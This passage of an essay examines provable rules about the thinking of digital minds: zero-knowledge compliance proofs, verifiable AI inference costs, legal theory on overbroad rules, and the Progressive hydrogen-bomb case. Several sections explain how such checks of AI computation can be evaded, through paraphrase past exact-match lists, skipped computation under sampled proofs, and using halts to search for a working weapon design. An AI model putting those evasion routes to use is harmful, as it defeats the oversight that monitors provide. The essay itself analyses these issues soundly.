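# Overbroad formal rules about thought and the legitimate thinking they forbid

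## What a compliance proof checks and who bears its mistakes

A formal rule about thought is a test that a machine can apply to a mind's thinking, and it is overbroad when it also catches harmless thinking. Such rules are mostly theoretical for humans, because nobody can record what a brain does step by step. They would be more practical to apply to a digital person, a mind that runs as a computation and whose interests count morally, such as an emulation of a human brain or an artificial mind of another design. Whoever ran the computer could record every step and refuse to run the next one.

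Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a society with digital minds would need to govern what happens on any hardware able to run them, including private computers, because an owner could secretly create, imprison or torment someone there. To protect privacy, they suggest, among other things, a digital inspector that sees everything, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of the visit. Cryptography offers a way to do without the inspector. The computer running the digital person could prove that the person's thinking obeyed a certain rule without revealing anything else. This would solve much of the privacy problem, but it would not help a thinker whose harmless thought breaks a badly written rule, and better enforcement would make that thinker more likely to be caught.

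### From a thought to a proof

The trace of a computation is the complete record of its steps. A predicate is a yes-or-no test that a machine can apply to a trace. A compliance proof is a cryptographic proof that a trace passes a predicate, and it reveals little or nothing else about the trace.

The compliance proof relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives a small working example in which a trading program prepares a client's order and a risk program must check only that the order is within the client's limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 and the order is 7,400. The trading program first publishes a commitment, C = vG + rH, where v is the amount, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public elements of an algebraic group.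 Nobody can work out the amount from C, and the trading program cannot later claim that C stood for a different one. Anyone can now compute 10,000·G − C, which is a commitment to the difference, 2,600, without learning that difference. The trading program then proves that the hidden difference lies between zero and a large fixed bound. An order of 12,000 would give −2,000, which is outside the range, so no one could produce a proof that passed. The proof reveals only that the order is within the limit. Making it took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0.

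The same method works for a whole trace, though a trace is a far larger secret than an amount of money. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that any computable function can be rewritten as a circuit of additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime. The prover then shows that it holds a secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is now the circuit, x the public input and y the public output. In a compliance proof, w would be the trace, x would include a commitment to it, and y would be the predicate's "yes".

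*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes on one published system, and that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving is getting faster, and the fastest system in the paper's comparison proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) a second on one graphics processor. These proofs certify that a declared model ran on a declared input. A compliance proof would have to certify a mind's computation in the same way, and also prove the result of applying the predicate to the record.

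Earlier work proposed similar arrangements for programs and network traffic. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), an operating system publishes a safety policy and accepts a program from an untrusted source if it comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The closest precedent is the scheme in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, 2022). A middlebox is a network device that enforces the operator's policy on passing traffic, for instance by filtering the sites that users look up, which encryption makes difficult. In the scheme, the user's machine receives the policy when it joins the network, encrypts its traffic as usual, and sends a proof that the hidden content complies. The middlebox blocks the traffic if the proof fails. The paper brought the filtering of site lookups close to practical speed, and Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues came closer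 with a system called Zombie, which does most of the proving in the idle time between requests. A regime of provable rules about thinking would apply the same scheme to thoughts instead of web traffic.

Such a proof covers only the trace that someone committed to. Gopalakrishna stresses that, for the orders, a proof about a committed amount doesn't show whether that amount matches the client's actual record, and that the scheme protects anything only if the system refuses by default every action that arrives without a proof. For minds, this means that the computers themselves must be under control, since a person with access to an ungoverned machine would never need to prove anything. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes this kind of control for AI, in which data-centre chips would not run a program without a safety certificate.

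A compliance proof is only as good as the predicate it checks. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) simulates a scheme in which AI agents prove that an intended action fits a policy. One remaining risk it lists is a mistake in the circuit that opens a loophole. A mistake can also make harmless thoughts fail the test, even when the cryptography works correctly.

Rule-makers also can't leave the hard cases to a human judge without letting the judge read the thoughts. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an employer who needs to know that an employee is fit to work at heights but should not see the medical records, when reaching the conclusion takes a physician's judgement. The paper proves that no general method can verify, in zero knowledge, every computation that depends on outside answers like the physician's. Roughly, a checker has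 to ask the question again to confirm the answer, and the question can reveal the secret. The paper's solution is to have the physician cryptographically sign each answer so that nobody has to ask again, but the physician still sees the records. Likewise, a rule that left a board of scholars to decide which weapons research is genuine would work only if the board read the thoughts.

### The two harms, and three people who think near them

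Some rules would target dangerous knowledge, which does harm when someone shares it or acts on it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that where protection from biological weapons depends on keeping the necessary knowledge scarce, unrestricted help from AI in finding things out may pose unacceptable risks unless some other safeguard exists. But a digital person who worked out how to make a pathogen, and never told anyone or acted on it, would have injured nobody.

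Other rules would target mindcrime, which means creating a mind inside a computation and mistreating it. The worry rests on a premise from *Mindcrime*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, that a sufficiently advanced model of a person will be a person. If so, a digital person could abuse someone without any signal leaving the machine, so Bostrom and Shulman accept that protective rules may have to cover the private thoughts of AIs.

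The trace of a mindcrime contains the whole harm, including the victim, although the victim is hard to recognise. One proposed test, the nonperson predicate, may return only "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and must never return the first answer for a person. With dangerous knowledge, the trace contains only the beginning of the harm, because the rest depends on what the thinker later says, sells or builds. The result of a predicate against dangerous knowledge is therefore a guess, based on the thought, about what the thinker will do.

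Three invented digital persons serve as examples. A historian of weapons is writing about a twentieth-century nerve-agent programme and has to think through the chemistry to explain why one plant failed where another succeeded. A novelist is writing a torture scene and keeps imagining what the prisoner feels until the sentences come right. An ethicist wants to find out whether a certain kind of mind would suffer under certain conditions, and the most direct way is to model such a mind.

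None of them means any harm, but some of them could still cause it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital actor, like a human one, may play a character in pain, but may not use "method acting" that creates a character inside the actor's mind who really suffers while the actor feels no discomfort. The novelist could do either, and the finished page might read the same. The ethicist runs a greater risk of creating real suffering, because a model too simple to suffer may also be too simple to answer the ethicist's question.

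### Violations, flags and the words for error

A violation is a thought of the kind the rule-makers set out to prevent, whether or not the test catches it. A flag is the outcome when a stretch of thought fails the predicate, so that no one can make a compliance proof for it. Let V be the set of all violations among the thoughts checked, and F the set of all flagged thoughts. A perfect predicate would make F and V the same set. Actual predicates leave a remainder on both sides:

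- F \ V (F without V) holds the flagged thoughts that are not violations. This is the predicate's overbreadth.
- V \ F (V without F) holds the violations that the predicate missed.

Suppose a computer checks ten stretches of thought, numbered 1 to 10. The violations are V = {2, 7}, and the stretches that fail the predicate are F = {2, 4, 5}. The overbreadth is then {4, 5}, the set of missed violations is {7}, and the predicate correctly flags number 2.

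Everything outside V is legitimate cognition, meaning thinking that does none of the harm the rule was made to prevent. The novelist's scene may be tasteless and badly written and still be legitimate. A false positive is always legitimate cognition that the predicate flags, and a false negative is always a violation that it does not flag. This convention needs stating because the computer issues a proof when a thought passes, so someone who took the proof as the "positive" result would call a wrongly certified violation a false positive.

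V depends on the harm the rule-makers had in mind, not on the wording of the predicate. If it depended on the wording, every flagged thought would be a violation by definition and no rule could be overbroad. People who disagree about the harm will therefore disagree about the overbreadth. For example, someone who thinks that no model in the ethicist's computer could feel anything will count every flag on the ethicist as a false positive.

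The two errors also harm different people. A false positive harms the thinker and whoever would have read the history or the novel. A false negative harms the victims of the weapon or the mind inside the computation. Neither error harms the rule-maker directly, but the rule-maker is likely to hear much more about a missed atrocity than about a book that was never written. That is a reason to expect a safety margin, the zone of probably harmless cases that a rule-maker deliberately flags to miss fewer violations. Thinkers caught in the margin will ask for a carve-out, an exception written into the predicate for a described kind of legitimate cognition. Their number depends partly on the base rate, the share of all checked thoughts that are violations.

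### When a flag stops the thought

When an officer wrongly stops a driver, the driver loses an hour but can still use it to prepare a complaint. Where unproven computation is not allowed to run, a flag stops the thinking itself, because the next step does not execute. The flag may also block the complaint. To contest it, the historian has to explain what she was working out, and if the explanation needs the same chemistry, it fails the predicate too.

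The familiar objections to punishing thought hardly apply to such a regime. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen objected that nobody could prove the offences, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added that trying to find them would involve vast intrusions into privacy. Compliance proofs largely answer both objections. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, finds such objections too weak in any case, since a settled intention to kill can be dangerous, wrongful and provable. He relies instead on a right of mental integrity, which is a right to be free from direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. The state may question someone who intends a crime, argue with her, follow her and stand ready to thwart the attempt, but it may not drug her until the intention dissolves. He adds the Enforceability Constraint, under which the state may punish only what it may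 in principle stop by force simply because it is wrong. Since the state may not stop a thought by force on that ground, it may not punish one either.

According to this argument, punishing thought is an indirect form of mind control, and it is wrong because direct mind control is wrong. A computer that blocks any thought lacking a compliance proof comes very close to direct mind control.

Defenders of the regime have a good reply in the case of mindcrime. Mendlow allows that the state may sometimes disrupt a mental state on more urgent grounds than its wrongfulness, and the thoughts he discusses contain no one else. Stopping a thought that contains a victim looks more like breaking down a door to reach a child. The method still matters, since Arbital treats stopping and erasing a conscious program as murder, so the rescuers would have to pause the computation and keep the victim's state.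 But the reply works only for thoughts in V. A false positive contains no one to rescue, so the thinker's complaint keeps its full strength. For dangerous knowledge, the urgent ground is weaker from the start because it rests on a forecast of what the thinker will do.

Human-rights law makes a similar distinction. In *Freedom of thought*, his report as United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, Shaheed (2021) notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought absolutely, even in a public emergency, while states may limit expression to protect safety or the rights of others. He examines four proposed attributes of the right: not having to disclose one's thoughts, not being punished for them, not having them impermissibly altered, and living in an environment that enables thinking. A well-made compliance proof would largely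 respect the first attribute, but a halt is in tension with the third and fourth. The absolute rule probably cannot settle the case of mindcrime, because when the Covenant was written, a thought alone could have no victim.

Wallace-Wolf (2021) argues in *Think Again* that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking. On his account, thinking partly consists of forming the beliefs and intentions that seem justified to oneself, even if they are not, so the interest extends to false and odious thoughts. On this view, the novelist loses something when the scene halts, even if she would have thrown it away the next morning.

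Speed and copying add to the loss. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, waiting an hour for a human reviewer would feel like waiting about six weeks. Software is also easy to copy exactly, so a predicate that wrongly flags one historian will flag every copy of her at the same point in the same thought.

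No such regime exists, and nobody has shown that any present AI system is a digital person, though Bostrom and Shulman do not think it obvious that none is conscious to some degree. The evidence on overbroad rules therefore has to come from neighbouring fields: the philosophy of punishment and of thought, laws that restrict information or forbid certain depictions, the automated scanning of messages and files, and the safety filters that companies placed around their AI models in 2025 and 2026. The filters are the closest comparison because they also apply automated tests, at great scale, to material about weapons and cruelty. But someone whose question a filter refuses can keep thinking about it, open a book, or try another service, while a digital person on a governed computer has nowhere else to think. Error counts for filters can therefore help estimate how often a predicate would go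 wrong, but not how much each mistake would harm the person it stopped.

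## Writing the rule: what it looks at, and why a checkable version grows wider

Anyone who writes a rule against nerve agents or mindcrime has to decide which feature of a thought the predicate will test. A trace records every step of the computation, so there are many features to choose from, but five cover most of what a rule-maker could want.

The topic is what the thought is about, such as nerve agents or torture. The content is the specific information or description in it, such as a reaction and its temperature, or a sentence about a prisoner's hands. An internal state is a condition of the computation or of some part of it, such as pain in a process that runs inside the thinker. An intention is what the thinker means to do. An act is anything that leaves the mind and affects the outside world, such as a message, an order for chemicals or a command to a machine. How much of a historian's,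 novelist's or ethicist's thinking a rule forbids depends greatly on which of these it covers.

| Feature tested | Historian of weapons | Novelist | Ethicist | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Flags nearly all her work on the nerve-agent programme | Flags the torture scene, however mild | Flags most thinking about suffering | Dangerous chemistry under a harmless heading |
| Content | Flags the chemistry, passes the politics | Flags vivid passages, whether or not anyone feels the pain | Flags a detailed plan of a suffering mind, even if it never runs | Paraphrase, code words, and pain that no description accompanies |
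| Internal state | Passes her | Passes a description, flags a character who really suffers | Flags a model that suffers or might | Dangerous knowledge in a calm mind; kinds of suffering the designers did not foresee |
| Intention | Passes her, unless it takes an imagined plan for a real one | Same, with the torturer's plans | Passes, even if the model suffers | Harm through curiosity or carelessness; plans that form later |
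| Act | Passes her until the chapter leaves | Passes her, but may stop the finished novel | Passes, whatever happens to the model | All harm that stays inside the computer |

A topic test is the easiest to write, but it most restricts the people who study a subject longest. The historian thinks about nerve agents for years, while a poisoner with a recipe may need only an afternoon. A content test at least separates her pages on the programme's politics from her pages on its chemistry. But it still depends on the words or symbols used to express a thought, and it treats a description of pain the same as pain.

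The harm in mindcrime is itself an internal state, so a test of internal states checks the right thing, but nobody knows how to write one. The nonperson predicate returns "don't know" for everything its designers could not rule out as a person in advance. A rule that treats "don't know" as a failure will flag much of what the ethicist does and perhaps some of what the novelist imagines.

An intention test comes closest to ordinary ideas of blame, and one that worked would clear all three thinkers. But a trace records steps without labelling any pattern of them as a plan. Somebody would have to train a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort things into classes) on traces of people with known plans. The classifier would then have to distinguish a person's own intentions from those they imagine for someone else, as when the historian imagines how the programme's director scheduled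 next month's production or the novelist works out what the torturer will do next. Even an accurate test would fail for mindcrime, because an ethicist who wants only to learn can still create something that suffers.

### Checking what leaves the mind

Human institutions have mostly regulated actions rather than thoughts. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) observes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that they govern physicians, judges and financial officers by setting requirements at the point of action, without monitoring how they deliberate. An American doctor may think what she likes about a controlled drug, but to prescribe it she needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration, each from a separate authority.

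Salfeld-Nebgen turns this into a procedure for AI agents, which can no longer carry out high-risk actions themselves. An agent declares a proposed action, and a central hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects a signed statement on each point from an independent source. Each signature covers the identifier, so nobody can reuse a statement for a different action. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule to the facts, refuses by default and logs the decision.

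This suits dangerous knowledge well. The historian could work through the chemistry for as long as she liked and would face a check only when a chapter left her computer. A reviewer would read the chapter, which she meant to publish anyway, but not her thoughts. The check would also come closer to the point where harm could occur.

Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a legitimate action requested for a bad reason gets through, as does a harmful goal split into legitimate steps. For digital persons, the rule-maker would also have to count copying and moving as acts, because a copy of the historian that moves to another computer takes her knowledge of chemistry with it. The rule-maker would then have to decide whether a mind with that knowledge may ever leave, and limiting where she can go would make the rule overbroad again.

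In mindcrime, the harm may be over before anything leaves the mind, and often nothing leaves at all. A rule-maker could move the boundary inward and treat launching a new process as an act, so that the ethicist would need a "definitely not a person" result before starting the model. This would cover many cases, because an ethicist would probably run such a model as a separate program. It would not cover a novelist who slips into what Bostrom and Shulman call method acting, because the character arises within her own thinking without a launch. To cover her, the predicate has to apply to the thinking itself.

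### Vehicles in the park

After choosing a feature, the rule-maker has to describe it, and legal philosophers have argued for decades about how many cases a description can settle. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the term's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used "open texture" to name the tendency of general terms to leave unforeseen cases unsettled. A judge in such a case has to consider what the rule is for.

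A predicate returns yes or no for every trace, so it has no penumbra when it runs. The doubtful cases still exist, and whoever writes the predicate decides all of them in advance, mostly without having thought of them. Hart warned that lawyers who froze the meaning of a term would be prejudging cases nobody had yet imagined. He added that rules could settle everything beforehand only if the world had a finite number of features and we knew them all. A trace is finite and completely recorded, but "weapon" and "pain" would be patterns across billions of steps, and nobody has a full list of those patterns.

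Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that purpose matters even in the clear cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet nobody can tell whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for. The historian's archive holds something similar, a complete and correct production sheet for a nerve agent, which the archivists keep as evidence of what a government did. Any accurate test for workable designs will flag the sheet. Although it is kept as evidence, someone could still follow it, just as someone could drive Fuller's truck off its pedestal.

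Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, described the problem in general terms in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). On his account, every rule has a factual condition that triggers it, and rule-makers choose that condition because it usually accompanies what they want to prevent. A restaurant that wants to spare its customers annoyance bans dogs. The ban keeps out dogs that would annoy nobody and does nothing about other sources of annoyance, so it is both too broad and too narrow. Careful drafting reduces these errors, but some will remain as long as the condition differs from the purpose.

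Schauer does not think that this discredits rules. People who apply a purpose directly also make mistakes, and a rule that errs in predictable ways may err less than they do. The same defence is fair for compliance predicates, provided that someone compares the errors. The ethicist is still subject to a bad predicate, but an example of overbreadth is not enough to justify having no rule.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

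In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This might seem to support a much stronger objection, that no machine can check rules of this kind at all.

Suppose a tester could determine of any program whether it would ever print a weapon design. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P silently and prints a design if and only if P finishes. By testing Q, we could then determine whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

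Rice's theorem concerns what programs would do with no limit on time. A finished trace is a finite list of steps, so a predicate that goes through it with a fixed test always finishes. The list may be very long. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace of a 16,384-token text passing through a language model with 32 billion parameters. These do not fit in the memory of the machine that makes the proof, so it works through the model layer by layer. Rice's theorem has no bearing on this engineering problem. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, uses the theorem to argue that capability, performance and security cannot all be maximized in AI agents that can run any program, yet the checks on recorded outputs in the same paper finish without difficulty.

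The theorem matters again when a rule concerns something that has not happened. An ethicist might write out the full specification of a mind and never run it. A rule against specifying minds that would suffer if they ran depends on what a program would do, so no general test can correctly decide which specifications break it. A version of the same construction proves this, with a suffering mind in place of the printed design. This also applies to a rule against minds that would one day release a pathogen.

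Practical tests for such questions clear a program only when someone can show that it is safe. Necula and Lee's operating system works this way, so it refuses safe programs whose programmers have found no proof. Rice's theorem guarantees some such refusals, because a test that always gave an answer, never cleared an unsafe program and never refused a safe one would decide the question, which is impossible. The theorem does not strictly apply to a computer with finite memory, but deciding the question there would take a search far too long for anyone to carry out.

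A regime that checks finished traces must still consider what a thought might become, because it cannot wait for the thinker to finish. If it checked only at the end of the day, any mindcrime would already be complete. It would therefore have to check thought in stretches and issue a proof for each one before the next began. The shorter the stretch, the more often the predicate has to judge a half-formed thought. After the opening lines of the novelist's scene, for example, it is still unclear whether the prisoner will come to feel anything. The rule-maker can wait and risk letting a violation happen, or flag the scene on suspicion.

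### What a proof costs

The computation a proof requires gives rule-makers another reason to settle for a crude test. Zhou contrasts two kinds of proof. One existing system takes about 120 seconds to prove a complete pass through a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou's own method proves only that two texts, an agent's answer and the result of running the same request again, agree at more than a set share of their character positions. That proof takes 0.17 seconds for 1,024 characters and 0.75 seconds for 4,096. The shorter text needs a circuit of about 19,000 elementary equations, compared with some ten billion for the whole model. But the smaller proof doesn't show that the second text came from the declared model, so the verifier has to trust whoever ran the request again.

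Full proofs have become much faster in 2026, so the contrast is less stark than in Zhou's figures. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists a system that needed 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens through a model four times that size in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents another system, FlashProve, which by Solberg's account handles about 111 tokens a second when it works on 24 texts at once. Anthropic developed it so users could confirm which model produced a response, and suggests such proofs might also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

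Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they certify, and they are not zero-knowledge, so they reveal parts of the trace. FlashProve hides the model's weights. Its proving time is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to read the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), or 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If a digital person needed as much computation as Solberg's model, and one processor did the thinking and the proving in turn, the person would think for about two seconds and then wait a minute and a half.

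How far this favours crude predicates depends on what else the proof has to cover. Let c be the cost of proving relative to computing, and let p be the amount of computation that the predicate needs relative to the thought it checks. A proof that covers both the thinking and the predicate costs about c(1 + p) times as much as the thought. Take c = 45, which lies within Solberg's range, and three predicates of increasing ambition:

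- A search for forbidden phrases, with p = 0.001, brings the total to about 45.
- A classifier a tenth the size of the mind, with p = 0.1, brings it to 49.5.
- A simulation that needs twenty times as much computation as the thought, with p = 20, brings it to 945.

On these figures the phrase search takes only a tenth less compute than the classifier, so saving compute would be a poor reason to choose it. The difference grows if the governed computer attests to its own records, so that only the predicate needs a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the entire trace of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a full proof in an older system. The compute needed for the compliance proof then falls to roughly c × p, which is 0.045 for the phrase search and 4.5 for the classifier. Rule-makers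 governing a whole society of digital persons would be considerably tempted to choose the cruder phrase search, because it would take a hundredth of the compute.

Requiring proofs also burdens the thinker. Solberg's proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, so the system replaces the original model with an integer version. On a standard sample of text, the two versions chose the same next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The conversion mostly preserved abilities, and on two other models the integer versions scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A digital person might still object to a conversion that could change roughly one word in seven. On some inputs, an intermediate number also leaves its permitted range, and an honest prover cannot complete the proof. A regime that halts unproven thought would then stop the thinker even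 though she had broken no rule.

Song avoids the conversion by leaving the model as it is and checking random samples of its computation within a tolerance for rounding. The method is meant to keep an honest service from failing to produce a proof more than once in about a million responses. That rate is excellent for a commercial service, but a digital person who needed a proof for every second of thought would be wrongly halted about every twelve days of its own thought. At a thousand times human speed, that would be under twenty minutes of real time.

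Sampling can also make a rule too narrow. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the work of proving rises roughly in proportion. The default settings make sense for catching a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, because that fraud affects nearly every step. They would very probably miss a minute of torture in a long day of thought. Saving computation can therefore make a rule too wide if the predicate tests too little, or just as easily too narrow if the check covers too little of the trace.

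### One rule in three versions

A rule-maker could turn the rule "no workable weapon design" into a predicate in at least three ways, and each causes trouble for the historian.

The simplest version is an exact match. The rule-makers collect known designs and flag any trace that shares a long enough run of characters with the collection. Publishing the collection would reveal the designs, so it has to stay secret, and the predicate contains only a commitment to it. This is easy to do cryptographically. Gopalakrishna notes that tests of range, set membership and threshold, and Boolean combinations of these, translate well into circuits, while matters of judgement do not.

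An exact-match predicate stops the historian on the first page of the production sheet in her archive. She could not have known it would, because she cannot see the list. The same predicate passes a poisoner who has put the sheet into his own words, and a chemist with a new design. Small differences in wording easily defeat such comparisons. When Zhou repeatedly gave each of nine AI models the same request, with settings that should make answers repeat, a model's answers agreed on average at only 54 per cent of character positions. The figure was 99 per cent for the most consistent model and 17 per cent for the least. An exact-match predicate will probably flag few thoughts overall, but many of the people it flags will be those who read old documents for their work.

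A classifier handles paraphrase better. It gives each stretch of thought a score between 0 and 1, and the predicate flags any stretch that scores at or above a threshold. Gopalakrishna thought that proving a model had run correctly would take far too much computation to do inside an agent's working loop, but Solberg's figures suggest it is closer to feasible, at least for small classifiers. Such a proof would show that the classifier produced the score, but the score could still be wrong.

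Suppose that a poisoner's careful notes score 0.55, the historian's chapter 0.62 and a clumsy attempt at a weapon 0.80. A threshold of 0.5 flags all three, while a threshold of 0.7 flags only the weapon attempt. Because the poisoner's notes score lower than the historian's chapter, any threshold that flags the notes also flags the chapter.

Zhou had a similar problem when trying to detect whether someone had secretly replaced one AI model with another. Pairs of computer programs scored either above 0.95 or below 0.5 for similarity, and no single threshold gave both few false alarms and good detection. Zhou therefore used four measures of similarity and flagged an answer if any one of them fell below its own threshold. This improves detection but also produces more flags. If each of four tests wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless thoughts, together they flag between 2 and 8 per cent, or about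 7.8 per cent if their errors are independent. A rule-maker who adds a second classifier to make up for a weak one will usually widen the rule in the same way.

The remaining version tests function, flagging a trace if the design in it would work, whatever the wording. This is the most faithful reading of the rule. But the historian's notes, like most real notes, leave steps out, and the test has to fill them in to find out whether the design would work. The checking machine then holds a finished weapon design that the historian never had. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the design from the verifier, but the design still exists on the computer that made the proof, which may well be the historian's.

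An accurate functional test also shows the thinker whether her design works, because her thought halts only if it does. Song makes a related point about proofs of AI responses. Whether the provider can produce a proof depends on hidden values inside the model, so after enough requests the refusals alone reveal information. Similarly, if a design works only above a certain value of some quantity, and there are 1,024 possible values, the thinker can find the lowest one that works in ten attempts, as long as the regime lets her resume after each halt. A rule-maker could hide this information by deliberately flagging many designs that would fail, but that would make the rule overbroad.

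Even a perfect functional test would flag the historian, because her account of the successful plant contains a design that works. Her notes meet the rule's condition but do none of the harm the rule-makers feared, just as Fuller's truck is a vehicle but disturbs nobody.

### When precision forces a rule to be too wide

A provable rule about thought can be precise without being overbroad. A predicate that flags nothing is entirely precise and forbids no legitimate thinking, though it misses every violation. The exact-match list also errs mostly by missing violations. Where a rule's purpose is itself formal, a predicate can fit it exactly, as with Gopalakrishna's limit on a client's order or a cap on the number of copies that a digital person may run.

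A weaker claim does hold. A rule that misses no violations is overbroad whenever some legitimate thought shares with a violation all the features the rule depends on. To prove this, let φ(t) be the features of a trace t on which the rule's predicate depends. If φ(a) = φ(b), the predicate must give a and b the same result. So if a is a violation and b is legitimate thought, a predicate that flags a also flags b. Exceptions and credentials work by adding a feature, such as a historian's licence, that distinguishes the two.

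With dangerous knowledge, such pairs can exist even if φ(t) is the entire trace. Imagine two exact copies of the historian, with identical thoughts up to this evening. Next week someone will bribe one of them to sell the chemistry. Because their traces are the same, a rule that stops that copy tonight also stops the other. Better classifiers and proofs that take less computation cannot remove this overbreadth. Waiting for the act can remove it, but the response may then come too late.

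Mindcrime is more hopeful in this respect, because the victim is part of the computation that the trace records. If suffering depends only on the computation, two identical traces contain the same victims or none, and a predicate that used the whole trace could in principle flag every violation and nothing else. On that view, which people who think suffering also depends on the physical machine will doubt, a rule against mindcrime is overbroad because we don't know which patterns matter and are reluctant to spend resources testing them. Both problems could diminish.

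The argument also assumes that the rule-maker wants to catch every violation. One who tolerates some misses may let the careful poisoner go and spare the historian. Few are likely to accept misses where weapons are concerned, and some add a safety margin, as Anthropic does with filters on its models. Suppose that a threshold of 0.5 would have caught every poisoner in the classifier's test data, and the rule-maker sets it at 0.4. Everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.5 is then flagged to catch poisoners nobody has seen yet, though the rule-maker knows that most people in that range are probably harmless.

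## Studying weapons: historians, doctors and defenders

The law has forbidden some knowledge about weapons for decades, and the American rule on nuclear weapons depends almost entirely on the topic of the information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only if the government declassifies it. The definition doesn't mention where the data came from, so, as Goodale (1979) explained in *Born Classified*, the government need not show that anyone classified the information, leaked it or took it from an official file. A physicist who works out a weapon design on her own has produced restricted data, and so has a historian who reconstructs one from old newspapers.

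The physicist may keep thinking, but the Act forbids her to communicate, transmit or disclose the data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The prohibition covers data by topic, but she breaks it only by passing the data on.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The rule's first major test was an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland thought that citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. In February 1979 his editors at *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The officials replied that much of the text was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

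In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) stopped publication of an article's technical passages. The defendants argued that any diligent reader could find the material in public sources. The government answered that it could restrict even public information if someone had "synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Warren found that some concepts in the article were not public, but he also gave weight to the skill that went into assembling the rest. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

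Collating scattered public sources is also how historians work. Warren did distinguish the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print in 1971. One of his reasons was that the Papers contained historical data about events three to twenty years old. But the first hydrogen bomb had exploded some twenty-six years earlier, and Warren used that date against the magazine, reasoning that if the design were easy to find, more than five countries would have had the bomb by then.

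His reasoning about time is a bigger problem for a historian of weapons. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he feared that it would give a medium-sized nation "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Pointing out the omission would have saved them that year. The hypothetical historian of the nerve-agent programme, who wants to explain why one plant failed where another succeeded, is writing almost entirely about blind alleys of this kind.

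Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy. That may be right, but a historian with a technical question does need them.

The court decided the case by comparing two possible errors. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The argument is serious, but it favours suppression whenever someone can describe a large enough disaster, however little the article would contribute to it.

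The injunction didn't last. The magazine asked the court to lift it because other publications had since revealed the three key concepts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) summarises this argument as "the secret is out". According to Today in CLH's *The Secret That Exploded*, the government dropped the case, the article appeared in November 1979, and independent experts argued that it had contained no secret. The physics in it had not changed since March. Even while the injunction stood, Morland was free to think about the bomb. On a governed computer, a predicate for restricted data would have stopped him while he was still working out the design.

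### The reasonable excuse

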